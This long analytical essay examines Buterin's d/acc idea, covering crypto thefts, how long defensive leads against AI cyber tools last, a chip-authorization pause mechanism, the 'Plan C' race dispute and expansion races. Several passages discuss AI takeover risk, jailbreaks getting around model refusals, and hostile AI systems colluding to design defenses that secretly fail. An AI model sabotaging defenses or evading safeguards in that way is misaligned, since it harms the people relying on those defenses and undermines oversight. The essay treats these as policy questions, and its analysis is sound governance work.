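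To stay resilient, Ethereum also limits how quickly validators can withdraw their deposits, since a sudden mass departure would make it easier to attack. In October 2026, the wallet company MetaMask began precautionary withdrawals after a problem with its staking infrastructure. *Ethereum's $2B Validator Exit Queue Tests Staking Liquidity* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the withdrawal queue passed $2 billion. The blockchain kept running normally, but owners had to wait for their money.

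### What thieves have stolen

No known theft has come from a failure of Ethereum's core protocol, but thieves have taken large sums from the people and software around it. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that more than $3.4 billion was stolen across all blockchains from January to early December 2025, as reported by Asia Times. Three hacks accounted for more than two thirds of the total, according to Fortune (2025).

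The largest was the theft of about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from the exchange Bybit, which the FBI attributed to North Korea. Bybit required several employees to approve each large transfer, so stealing one person's key would not have been enough. But the attackers had tampered with the website the employees used for approvals, so they saw what looked like a routine transfer and signed a different one. Ethereum then carried out the instruction correctly, and no one could reverse it. Requiring several approvals did little good because all the approvers relied on the same website.

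The pattern continued in 2026. CryptoPotato's *Crypto Hacks Drain $1.1B in First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that the security company Blockaid counted 212 incidents. Nearly four in five attacks exploited flaws in code, but misuse of privileged keys, which let their holders move funds or change a program, accounted for about $790 million of the $1.1 billion. Blockaid linked 55 percent of the stolen money to North Korea. The biggest loss was $292 million from KelpDAO, where attackers forged a message between two blockchains. The next was $285 million from Drift, which runs on the Solana blockchain.

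Neither theft exploited the code of a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, according to Protos' *Crypto hackers snatch over $1B in 68 incidents this year* (2026). Protos describes thieves who spend a long time winning employees' trust to reach important machines. It also cites a security executive who thinks smart contracts themselves have become much safer.

The programs are still far from safe. Protos cites an estimate that decentralized finance, which uses programs instead of banks for lending and trading, loses 3.37 percent of its assets a year to flaws in those programs. At that rate, someone earning 4 percent interest would lose most of it on average. The estimate covers five years, so it may overstate the current danger.

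Owners can keep their own keys instead of using exchanges, which leaves no billion-dollar target. But Fortune reports 158,000 thefts from personal wallets in 2025, and Chainalysis's figures imply that these averaged less than $5,000 each. Cheap, automated scams make small wallets worth attacking, much as cheap drones do for small generators. North Korea can also spend what it steals no matter how well its victims recover, so Ethereum's ability to keep running doesn't make these thefts less profitable.

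### When defense needs a center

In *d/acc*, Buterin describes an "inherent tie" between defense and decentralization. Ukraine's rooftop panels and Ethereum's separate clients support this claim, because in both cases having many independent parts helps the whole system survive. Starlink fits the claim less well because its equipment is dispersed but its control is centralized. The Ethereum thefts also fit less well, because control of the network is so dispersed that nobody can stop a thief.

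Central control can help when defenders have to act quickly. In September 2025, a monitoring company detected suspicious activity at Venus, a lending program, 18 hours before an attack. Venus paused its operations soon after the attack and recovered the money within hours, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise*. A program that nobody could pause would not have had that option. Ukraine's government also depended on a large company to save its records. As the invasion began, it arranged to copy population, land and tax data onto portable drives from Amazon's cloud business, while Russia attacked the government's own servers with missiles and malware.

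Buterin writes in *My techno-optimism* that the need to filter spam has made email "very oligopolistic", because it is now hard to run an independent mail server. He also let donors in a quadratic funding round pay to reduce a project's funding, and many people hated it. He concluded that groups find it harder to respond to harm together than to reward good work, which is why even democratic organizations often leave responding to harm to a central board.

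He usually replies that the center is often the source of the danger, as the Beryslav episode would illustrate if the reports are accurate. He also looks for decentralized substitutes, such as using a blockchain to charge for each email, which could make spam expensive without a central filter. At a tenth of a cent each, someone who sends 30 emails a day would pay 3 cents, while a spammer who sends 10 million would pay $10,000. This would deter spam with a low success rate, but not fraud that earns more than it costs to send.

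Decentralized systems tend to become centralized because relying on a large provider is convenient. In January 2026, Buterin said Ethereum had to "take back lost ground" in letting people use it without trusting others, as ForkLog's *Buterin Advocates a Return to Ethereum’s Core Values* (2026) reports. He wants ordinary people to be able to run a node at home again. He also proposes a "walkaway test", which an application passes if it keeps working after its developers disappear. Particle.news' *Buterin Urges Ethereum to Be Globally Usable and Truly Decentralized* (2026) adds that he wants users not to notice when Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, fails, as it did in November 2025.

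Even Buterin accepts central control in one emergency, the arrival of dangerous AI. His fallback is to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only if three international bodies all signed a weekly authorization, and *d/acc* specifies that at least one must have no military ties. Each authorization would cover every chip or none, so the bodies could not favor one company or country. But any one body could stop all the chips by refusing to sign, as could an attacker who disabled one body's signing system.

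This plan keeps the center but limits what it can do. A lending program could do the same with a switch that stops withdrawals for a day but cannot move money. Its operators could interrupt a theft, and a criminal who stole the key to the switch could delay withdrawals for a day but could not take any money.

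## How long a defensive lead can last

A company that installs a verified program keeps the protection until the program or the threats to it change. If a company gets a powerful flaw-finding tool six months before criminals do, its advantage ends after six months unless it has used the tool to repair something. Early access to tools is therefore useful mainly as time to install lasting protection, because only installed protection could last for the decades or centuries that selection usually needs.

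### What wears away installed protection

Installed protection can weaken even if attackers learn nothing. Filters clog, ultraviolet lamps dim, and a programmer who adds a feature to a verified program has to prove the new version secure.

Success can also lead people to give up a protection. After smallpox disappeared in the late 1970s, countries stopped vaccinating the general public, which was sensible because the vaccine had side effects. But most people alive today have never had the vaccine, so an attacker who obtained the virus could now do more harm than in 1970.

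Attackers can defeat other protections by doing something the designers thought impractical. RSA, a widely used encryption method, is secure only if nobody can quickly find two large prime numbers from their product. A programmer can prove that her program implements RSA correctly, but nobody has proved that this calculation is hard, and a large enough quantum computer could do it quickly. According to the AI blogger thezvi in *AI #197*, the US government and eight technology companies urged a rapid move in December 2026 to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand such computers.

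Replacing encryption late does permanent damage, because attackers can record encrypted messages now and read them when they have the means. A later upgrade can't protect messages they have already recorded. Suppose a suitable quantum computer is 12 years away, a company needs 5 years to replace its encryption, and its messages must stay secret for 10 years. Attackers will be able to read all the messages it sends between the end of year 2 and the end of year 5 while they are still sensitive.

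The habit of building defenses could also fade. A critic on an online forum argued in 2025 that d/acc depends on people who build only technologies that meet its standard, and on a public that admires them for doing so. For the program to work in 2200, each generation has to pass both attitudes on to the next. The critic grants that religions, markets and democracy have spread themselves for centuries, but considers such cultures extremely difficult to create. He would rather leave future generations with incentives to build defenses than with a culture of building them.

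This objection applies strongly to protections that are useful only during an attack, such as smallpox vaccination today, but much less to protections that benefit their owners every year. People will keep buying solar panels for the cheap electricity whether or not anyone remembers d/acc, and programmers will keep copying a free verified library because it saves them work. A funder who wants protection to last therefore has a reason to prefer defenses with everyday benefits.

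Even these need replacing. The same critic points out that a household can own a solar panel, but only a large industrial group can make one. Owners who are independent from day to day might still depend on a few factories for replacements every 25 or 30 years.

### A head start measured in months

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that two leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't keep it from criminals. If defenders start using the best closed models as soon as they appear but need 12 months to upgrade their systems, attackers with open models can exploit the remaining weaknesses for 5 to 8 months.

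Those figures describe the last organization to finish. If organizations complete their upgrades at a steady rate over *U* months, and attackers get the tool after *L* months, a proportion (*U* − *L*)/*U* of them is still unprotected at that point. These organizations stay exposed for another (*U* − *L*)/2 months on average. Multiplying the two gives the average exposure across all organizations:

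(*U* − *L*)² / 2*U*

| Months to upgrade, *U* | Months before attackers have the tool, *L* | Longest exposure | Still unprotected when attackers get the tool | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 8 months | 67% | 2.7 months |
| 12 | 7 | 5 months | 42% | 1.0 month |
| 6 | 4 | 2 months | 33% | 0.3 months |
| 6 | 7 | none | 0% | none |

Starting from the first row, three extra months of lead reduce the average exposure from 2.7 months to 1.0. Halving the upgrade time instead reduces it to 0.3. Helping organizations install repairs may therefore do more good than an equal effort to keep tools away from attackers, particularly since rivals and thieves can shorten the lead at any time.

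Twelve months is only an assumption, and some organizations never upgrade. The lead could also be shorter than the institute's figures suggest, because attackers can steal a closed model or get around its safeguards.

A single period of exposure might do limited damage, but each new generation of models can start another. In an earlier example, conditional aggressors gained share if defenses lapsed more than a sixth of the time. If a new generation arrived every two years and caused 5 to 8 months of exposure, defenses would lapse 21 to 33 percent of the time. Conditional aggressors would then gain share even though defenses held most of the time.

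Defenders can escape this cycle by using each head start to remove whole classes of flaws instead of individual ones. A proof that a program never reads memory it shouldn't will still hold when attackers get a better model. Patching one such error leaves the others for attackers to find with that model.

### Giving defenders the tool first

Anthropic tried to create this kind of head start in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their software. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes the project as an attempt to forestall a cybersecurity crisis.

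This approach helps browsers and other widely used software more than it helps a hospital's unmaintained programs. Anthropic also couldn't control how long the head start lasted, because a rival's model with comparable abilities, GPT-5.5, soon became generally available.

OpenAI restricted what most users could do with GPT-6 Astra as well as when they could get it. In its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, it said that a limited set of organizations would get the model first and that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days. Defenders can't repair much in a few days, so their lead depended mainly on the public version refusing advanced cyber requests while a small group of testers could use the model's full abilities. This lead is fragile if users can get around the refusals as easily as Buterin believes.

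OpenAI had also paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more safety tests. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, calls this admirable but points out that every week of restraint lets rivals attract customers, investors and researchers with a better model. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. A head start that depends on one company's restraint may therefore end when a less careful rival catches up.

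Developers of open-weight models have to decide what to withhold before release, because they can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Moonshot, for example, chose to limit the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and later training exercises, but kept general programming skills. In results that nobody outside the company has verified, the model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures.

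iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* reports that Buterin supports these measures partly because they delay threats, but the delay may be short. The filtered model still scored higher than its predecessor, so attackers who rely on Moonshot's models will be better equipped than before. They can also try again after a failure. If each attempt had an independent 81 percent chance of working, at least one of two attempts would succeed about 96 percent of the time, more often than a single attempt with the unfiltered version. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model that lacks a skill may fail every time. Even so, the filtering would probably hold back a patient attacker less than the 9.5-point gap suggests.

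Withholding tools can also hurt defenders. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that wide access is the best way to let people secure their own sites. He has a point about the many organizations that no AI company would choose for early access. He assumes that models are dangerous only when people misuse them, and says he would reconsider if he came to believe a model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

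### When AI arrives before the defenses

AI safety researchers objected that upgrades that take a year, and vaccines that take six, are of little use if superintelligent AI arrives first. Buterin found this objection the most compelling. In January 2025, he was responding to a forecast of human-level AI around 2028 and superintelligence around 2031.

Some forecasts have become shorter since then. In November 2026, METR published a report on how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to thezvi, in *AI #194*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo responded by moving his baseline scenario for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, to 2027. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Thezvi thinks many people revised their forecasts too far, and advises readers to prepare both for a chaotic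 2027 and for a 2029 that looks mostly normal.

On such short timelines, d/acc would have almost no effect on which human institutions flourish. If aggressors start with half of all resources and their annual growth rate is 1 percentage point lower than that of peaceful agents, they still hold 48.8 percent after five years. Defenses might save many lives in that time, but any substantial selection would have to happen later, or among AI systems that copy themselves quickly.

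Buterin accepts that defenders may need more time than they have. If liability proved too weak, he would support the hardware mechanism described earlier, which would cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. He argues in *d/acc* that a year of "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacent work. The Covid emergency greatly sped up vaccine development, though the developers drew on decades of earlier research.

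Buterin chose the details of the mechanism to limit abuse. He expects the nuisance of going online every week for a signature to discourage anyone from extending the requirement from industrial chips to laptops. Because the hardware would enforce the pause, with random inspections to check it, a government would have trouble exempting its own armed forces. He prefers this to a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wants the United States to race to a decisive lead and then make China accept limits. Buterin argues that any restrictions people have to accept should be the same for everyone.

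Chips that companies have already bought would not have the lock. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip were lockable, half of all computing power could still run without signatures after one year, and about 6 percent could after four. A 90 percent cut would be possible after a little over three years, and a 99 percent cut after nearly seven. Governments would therefore have to start well before the emergency, or also register existing chips and verify where they are, as other proposals require.

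A pause on industrial chips also wouldn't work forever. Buterin calls it a stopgap because people will eventually be able to build something dangerous without those chips. He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. If the supercomputer has the power of 100,000 laptops, the gap closes by a factor of ten each year. At that rate, a 90 percent cut in computing power would delay developers by about one year and a 99 percent cut by about two. The delay could be longer, because researchers need chips to make that progress.

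### Defense in every domain

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that extra time would be enough. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers human extinction a likely result of current AI development. In their view, a world that lets powerful AI spread and relies on defense needs protection against each weapon of mass destruction, including those nobody has invented yet, before anyone uses it.

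They expect some technologies, such as biological weapons, to be much easier to use than to stop. Deterrence can sometimes make up for weak defenses, as it has with nuclear weapons, but it doesn't work on suicidal terrorists. Spreading AI among many owners doesn't help either if one of them can use extortion to gain power over the rest.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how demanding this requirement is. Suppose there are five kinds of catastrophic weapon, and that defense against each has a 98 percent chance of holding in any given year. Good protection against four of the weapons would not protect against the fifth, so all five defenses must hold. If failures are independent, the chance of that over 20 years is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. Raising it to 90 percent would require each defense to have about a 99.9 percent chance of holding each year.

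This argument is stronger for survival than for selection. Peaceful agents can gain share even if some kinds of attack remain profitable, as long as aggressors lose enough on the others. But aggressors can move to whichever domain has the weakest defenses, so peaceful agents benefit less than an average over all domains would suggest.

Barnett and Scher concede that d/acc might avoid some risks in practice, and suggest ways to improve it. Governments could control the supply of dangerous materials or monitor orders for synthetic DNA, which would reduce some biological risks with few drawbacks. They could also extend surveillance further, perhaps with AI monitors whose memories operators regularly erase to protect privacy. Buterin might accept checks on DNA orders, but broad surveillance would require the central control he designed d/acc to avoid.

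Other critics have pointed out that AI systems may design most future defenses. If the most capable systems were hostile and cooperated with each other, they could produce defenses that didn't work. Proof checkers partly solve this problem for software, but no equivalent exists for a vaccine or an air filter, so people would have to test these themselves.

Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "off switch" for AI, the technical and legal ability to stop dangerous development everywhere. Buterin's chip mechanism could be part of one. But he wants a year or two to build defenses, while Barnett and Scher want a halt that lasts until researchers can justify confidence that advanced AI is safe, which they think might take decades. If a laptop can match a supercomputer after five years, a halt that long would need much wider controls than Buterin is willing to accept.

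### The dispute over Plan C

In the autumn of 2026, Buterin and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, disagreed publicly about who should lead in AI and how the leader should use that lead.

Alexander's *Against SURA* responds to people who urge AI companies to stop building dangerous systems even if their rivals continue, a position he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". As quoted by thezvi in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, he takes its supporters to believe that safety-minded employees should quit, whatever their role, and that countries should restrict AI unilaterally. He objects that they have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

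Alexander's own first choice is an agreement between governments. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) endorses a proposal by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project that centers on the United States and China jointly regulating AI. Alexander's fallback is Plan C. As Buterin summarizes it, companies that take safety seriously would first race to widen their lead over those that don't. Just before AI became dangerously superintelligent, they would pause together and concentrate on making one system safe, then release it at the last moment before their rivals caught up.

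Alexander argues that a global agreement probably won't happen, so humanity's chances depend heavily on how well Plan C goes. If careful companies stop and careful employees quit, careless companies will be ahead when it matters.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) replies that companies have better options than racing or surrendering. A company could stop training more capable models, move its staff to safety research and products, and resume training if its rivals did not follow. Such a pause would pressure rivals without giving up the lead permanently. It would also be easier to start than a coordinated pause, because the company could define it to suit its own teams.

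Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, attacks Plan C with a distinction he learned from Alexander's earlier essays. Symmetric weapons, such as violence, work equally well for good and bad people, while asymmetric ones, such as logical debate, work better for people who are right. Buterin considers Plan C symmetric because any group convinced of its own virtue could adopt it, and if every such group did, they would all race. He argues that in practice it is equivalent to the openly nationalist plans for AI dominance that Alexander would reject. He blames a shift among Bay Area AI thinkers from building large coalitions to trusting small ones.

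Buterin applies the same standard to defensive technology. A lead in general AI ability does not meet it, because whoever holds the lead can attack as well as defend. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he also expects Plan C to create mistrust among the safety-minded companies. He would rather spread defensive capacity widely, give more people access to open-weight AI, and split up the parameters of some models, presumably so that no single holder could run them alone.

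In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander sees the appeal of open models, suggesting that they could determine whether people end up as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs", but he warns that they leave nobody able to keep criminals out.

Alexander answered Buterin on X, and *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reproduces part of the reply. Alexander says he favors win-win bargaining too, which is why he ranks a mutual pause first and a pause among the careful companies second. But he doesn't think the better side has to surrender when bargaining fails. He opposes war but wouldn't ask arms manufacturers to stop supplying Ukraine, and he would like a world without nuclear weapons but wouldn't ask one country to disarm while its enemies kept theirs.

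Pace objects that the better side in these comparisons isn't building something that could kill everyone. He imagines drug cartels in Mexico preparing to overthrow the government, while a militia plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. A government that stopped the cartels would be very unlikely to reward the militia.

Much of the disagreement depends on how dangerous the careful company's own AI would be. Suppose the company has an even chance of finishing first if it stays in the race, and its AI would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 60 percent for its rivals' AI. The overall risk is then 40 percent if the company stays and 60 percent if it quits and nothing else changes, which supports Alexander. Quitting would be better only if it slowed the race or alarmed governments enough to bring the rivals' risk below 40 percent.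 But if the careful company's AI had a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, staying would mean an overall risk of 55 percent, and even a modest effect on its rivals would justify quitting.

Alexander's analogies fit if careful companies are much safer than their rivals, and Pace's fit if they are only slightly safer. How much safer they are depends partly on how much time Plan C gives them for safety work. Nobody knows how large their lead would be at the critical moment. If it were only the 4 to 7 months that separated open models from the frontier on cyber tasks, the companies would have to finish in that time work that Barnett and Scher think could take decades.

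Buterin's alternative also needs time, since hospitals and software companies have to install the defenses he wants to spread, but work done before the deadline stays useful. If a d/acc program runs out of time halfway through, half of the hospitals are still harder to attack, whereas a company following Plan C that runs out of time with its AI half understood must either release a system it doesn't trust or let a rival go first.

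## Expansion races between peaceful agents

A permanent defensive lead would stop agents from taking what others have, but it would not stop some from growing faster by reinvesting more of their income or reaching empty territory sooner. So even if d/acc prevented all conquest, most of the future's resources could still end up with agents that few people would have chosen.

### Growth without attacks

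In the growth model used earlier, all agents would have grown at the same rate in a world without attacks. Suppose instead that there are two peaceful kinds of agent, and that both earn 4 percent a year on their resources. Fast agents reinvest three quarters of this income and grow by 3 percent a year. Slow agents reinvest half and spend the rest on music, holidays and care for the old, so they grow by 2 percent. If *g*₁ and *g*₂ are these two rates, and both kinds suffer the same losses from attackers and spend the same on defense, then:

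- growth of fast agents = *g*₁ − *d* − *xpV*
- growth of slow agents = *g*₂ − *d* − *xpV*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the fast agents' advantage:

*s* = *g*₁ − *g*₂

The chance of a successful attack, *p*, has dropped out, and so has the cost of defense. Perfect, free defense would make both kinds richer, but the fast agents would still grow 1 point a year faster. If both start with equal resources and nobody attacks, this is what happens:

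| Years | Fast agents' share | Slow agents' resources, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73% | about 7 times |
| 200 | 88% | about 50 times |
| 500 | over 99% | about 20,000 times |

Nobody has robbed the slow agents, and they are far richer than before, but they have lost nearly all their relative influence.

A one-point difference in growth is large in this model. Lowering attackers' chance of success from 20 to 10 percent also reduced their relative growth by one point, so an aggressor could offset the effect of better defenses by reinvesting more.

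Growth at a steady percentage can't continue forever. According to *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024), exponential colonization is mathematically impossible because every colonist takes up some space. If humanity's energy use grew by 3 percent a year, it would reach the sun's entire output in about a thousand years. Further growth would require reaching other stars, and nothing can travel faster than light. At a constant speed, the volume an agent can reach grows with the cube of travel time, so it increases by about 0.3 percent a year after 1,000 years and 0.03 percent after 10,000. By then, an agent's share depends less on reinvestment than on which stars it reaches first.

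### Why secure claims reward haste

Suppose two groups set out at the same time from the same place toward stars that nobody owns. One travels at 90 percent of the speed of light and the other at 89 percent. The faster group reaches a star 1,000 light-years away about 12 years before the slower one. If the slower group leaves 20 years earlier, it arrives first only at stars within about 1,600 light-years. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so most of it would still go to the faster group.

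The value of those 12 years depends on how easily a group can defend a star system. Suppose the system is worth 100 units. If the second group to arrive has an even chance of taking it, each group can expect 50 units, and arriving first brings no advantage. If the first group keeps the system 95 percent of the time, arriving first is worth 95 units and arriving second is worth 5, so each group would give up as much as 90 units to be first. Easier defense spares both groups the resources they would have used for fighting, but it gives them a reason to use those resources to arrive sooner.

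In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) modeled where such a race could lead. In his model, colonists settle around a star, build a colony and launch more ships toward stars farther out. Unless somebody can enforce property rights in unsettled systems, only the colonists who can sustain the highest average speed stay near the frontier.

If stars are 10 light-years apart and ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light, each journey takes 100 years. Colonists who stop for 10 years before launching new ships average about 9 percent of the speed of light. Those who first spend a century building a pleasant society average 5 percent, and their descendants find every new star already occupied, even if nobody wanted this result. *The Great Filter* adds that the same competition could favor faster and riskier probes on ever longer journeys.

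Selection of this kind needs many generations, and space settlement may not involve many. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's short journeys with long-range settlement, in which ships travel so far that only a few generations separate the first colonists from the last. Suppose haste raises a lineage's odds by 0.1 percent per generation. Crossing the galaxy in steps of 10 light-years takes 10,000 generations, which would multiply the odds by about 20,000, while two long journeys would raise them by only 0.2 percent. With so few generations, the values of whoever launched the first ships would matter far more than selection along the way.

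A similar race could begin within the solar system. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether the country that leads in AI could dominate economically without attacking anyone. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that claimed most of the solar system's resources would be far richer than all the others. Forethought is unsure whether a country with 60 percent of world output could claim more than 90 percent of those resources. If it could not, expanding into space would make an existing lead permanent but would not create a new one.

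Growth on Earth might also speed up as economies get larger, because AI would let a country turn its output directly into more workers. Suppose a country's growth rate in percent always equals its output, and two countries start with outputs of 3 and 2. The larger one has 60 percent of the total at first, 86 percent after 30 years and 98 percent after 33. (The formula makes its output infinite a few months later, so something would have to slow it down.)

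Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* discusses two main obstacles to a leading country doing so. Countries that trade with each other grow as one economy, so the leader would need more than half of world output to leave the rest behind. Other countries can also copy its technology. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader could probably outgrow everyone else, but only with a determined effort to prevent copying. A commenter on the paper expects copying to become much harder once AI systems do all the secret research, because no human employees would be left to leak it. Even a small nation with a large enough head start could then outgrow the world, unless others attacked it or cut off its trade.

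d/acc could weaken some of these obstacles. Strong military defenses would protect such a country from attack, and secure software would make its technology harder to steal. Buterin's preference for open designs works in the other direction, since rivals can copy anything its developers publish. On this particular problem, openness may help more than defense does.

### Agents that want only to expand

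In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk from July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers whether good values could lose out even if AI systems did exactly what their owners wanted. He separates two problems that people often confuse. In the first, competitors use up resources trying to outpace each other, although all would prefer to go slower. He is fairly optimistic about this problem because everyone would gain from an agreement.

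Agents that value growth and consumption of resources for their own sake pose a harder problem. Carlsmith calls them locusts, though he came to regret the word because it makes them sound like pests. "Pure expanders" is more neutral. Suppose an agent could reach the next galaxy slightly sooner by burning the whole of this one. Someone who wanted the galaxy as a home for people would refuse, and so would an agent that wanted to turn it into paperclips, since a burned galaxy yields no paperclips. A pure expander would burn it, and Carlsmith argues that no agreement could persuade it to stop, because stopping would mean giving up what it wants.

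That claim may be too strong. A pure expander might accept a limit if it expected to claim less without one, for example because its neighbors would otherwise unite against it. But where defense is easy, its neighbors would pose little threat.

Good values could also be a handicap against less extreme rivals. An agent might refuse to lie or cheat, or reject an effective strategy because it caused suffering. It might have to protect fragile human bodies, or spend resources making sure its successors shared its values. It might also want to think before acting, and one commenter on the talk worries that a race to launch space probes would favor those who don't. If two groups travel at the same speed and one spends 50 years deliberating before it leaves, that group arrives 50 years late at every star they both want.

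Carlsmith admits that he chose pure expanders because they are an especially difficult case, and that competition might never produce one. He doubts that their world would be entirely worthless, because they would need great intelligence to build spaceships and solve new problems, and consciousness might come with it. Still, he thinks the outcome could be bad enough to justify preventing such agents from arising or growing powerful, even though the control this requires would be dangerous.

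If defense is much easier than attack in space, agents with good values can keep what they have claimed. They also avoid an arms race that would probably suit a pure expander. But they don't get any of the stars that pure expanders reach first. Strong defense would also protect a colony whose rulers tortured its inhabitants, since nobody outside could intervene.

Another comment under the talk puts the chance that defense has the advantage in space at perhaps 80 percent, and estimates that leaving pure expanders alone would lose about 20 percent of the future's value on average. The calculation seems to be:

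0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 100% = 20%

This assumes that pure expanders ruin everything if defense is weak and nothing if it is strong. The second assumption is doubtful, because it overlooks what they claim first. If they reach 30 percent of all resources before anyone else, the expected loss is 44 percent:

0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 100% = 44%

Both figures are based on treating the expanders' territory as worthless, so they are too high if Carlsmith is right that it might contain something good. The 80 percent is a guess based on distance, since an attacker has to send weapons a very long way while a defender who is already there can prepare with few resources. But the most efficient structures for collecting a star's energy might be too large to dodge an attack. The estimate also leaves out vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that would spread through space and destroy everything it reached.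 The same commenter thinks there is perhaps a 40 percent chance that an advanced civilization could trigger it.

### How farming spread

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi describes a broader version of the problem. He defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad, and it can arise even if nobody values expansion for its own sake.

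His historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land, so they could support more people. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Hardly anyone still lives by hunting and gathering, though no one chose this outcome.

Assadi writes that farmers usually won when growing populations led them to fight hunter-gatherers over land, so their success doesn't clearly show that growth can transform the world without conquest. In Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he says that faster population growth let farmers "out fight" hunter-gatherers. Better defenses for hunter-gatherers might therefore have changed the result.

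Archaeology and genetics leave the amount of fighting uncertain. Farming crossed Europe at roughly 1 kilometer a year. In the 1970s, the archaeologist Albert Ammerman and the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza argued that population growth and short moves could explain this. In the simplest model of such a wave, the speed is:

*v* = 2√(*rD*)

Here *r* is the growth rate at the frontier, and *D* measures how widely people move. If the population grows by 2 percent a year and *D* is 12.5 square kilometers a year, farmers advance 1 kilometer a year without attacking anyone. But farmers who drove others off their land could have advanced at the same speed, so the match between the predicted and observed speeds doesn't rule out violence.

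Ancient DNA shows that most early European farmers descended mainly from Anatolian migrants, not local hunter-gatherers. In Britain, the newcomers' ancestry replaced nearly all of the earlier population's. DNA can't show how much of this replacement was due to killing rather than disease or smaller families. In some places the two ways of life coexisted for a long time. Ruth Bollongino and colleagues reported in 2013 that some people buried in a German cave had still lived by fishing and foraging about 2,000 years after farming reached the region. Conquest probably mattered much more in some places than in others.

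A farmer who cleared a forest took hunting land from the hunter-gatherers already using it, even if he never threatened them. Whether this counts as aggression depends on whose claims to the land people recognize. British officials treated Australia as land that belonged to nobody, and the country's High Court didn't reject that doctrine until 1992.

The Amish, a Christian community in North America that avoids much modern technology, are a clearer example of growth without violence. Their population doubles about every 20 years because they have large families and most of their children stay. Ten more doublings would turn 400,000 people into about 400 million. Assadi mentions them in the interview, but he also recommends a paper that disputes that high-fertility groups must eventually accelerate population growth.

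Assadi thinks that any of three conditions might prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or a strong defensive advantage. He argues that such a future would be hard to avoid without at least one of them. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 70 percent chance of no world government, a 60 percent chance that coordination will then also be weak, and a 50 percent chance that defense will then have no strong advantage. Multiplying these gives at least a 21 percent chance of an evolutionary future. Assadi doesn't argue for any particular estimate.

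Including defense on this list favors d/acc, because a group that can safely ignore its rivals can live as it likes. Assadi's example is the Andamanese, who lived by hunting and gathering on islands in the Indian Ocean that farmers could not reach until navigation improved. Some still do. But the sea protected only their islands, and farmers took nearly all the good farmland elsewhere. The example therefore supports d/acc as a way to preserve a way of life, but not as a way to preserve a group's share of the world.

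### Whether Buterin neglects growth

Buterin treats growth as a competitive force when he argues that restraint is unstable because cheats get ahead. In *d/acc*, he also expects humanity's "footprint" on the universe to keep increasing, and wants people to get better at protecting vulnerable people, animals and plants.

The 2025 essay also extends d/acc from technologies that help people survive to those that help them thrive, and argues that the two often overlap. This partly answers the objection, because a community that adopts such technologies can be both safe and productive. If the technologies raised the slow agents' growth from 2 to 2.5 percent, those agents would hold 38 rather than 27 percent of all resources after a century. But fast agents can adopt the same technologies, which would restore the gap.

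The essay does address growth in general, so the charge of neglect is fair only about first claims. It doesn't propose who should own the solar system's resources or how a slow community should respond to a faster but peaceful neighbor. Buterin is mainly concerned with the next few decades, and these questions are remote from that period, but they matter more to anyone who expects d/acc to shape which agents flourish in the long run.

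### Living beside a much larger neighbor

Supporters of d/acc can reply that being outgrown is much better than being conquered. The slow agents in the table are alive, free and about 20,000 times richer after 500 years. The agents that outgrew them are also non-aggressive, so d/acc has still favored peaceful agents over aggressive ones, as its supporters hoped.

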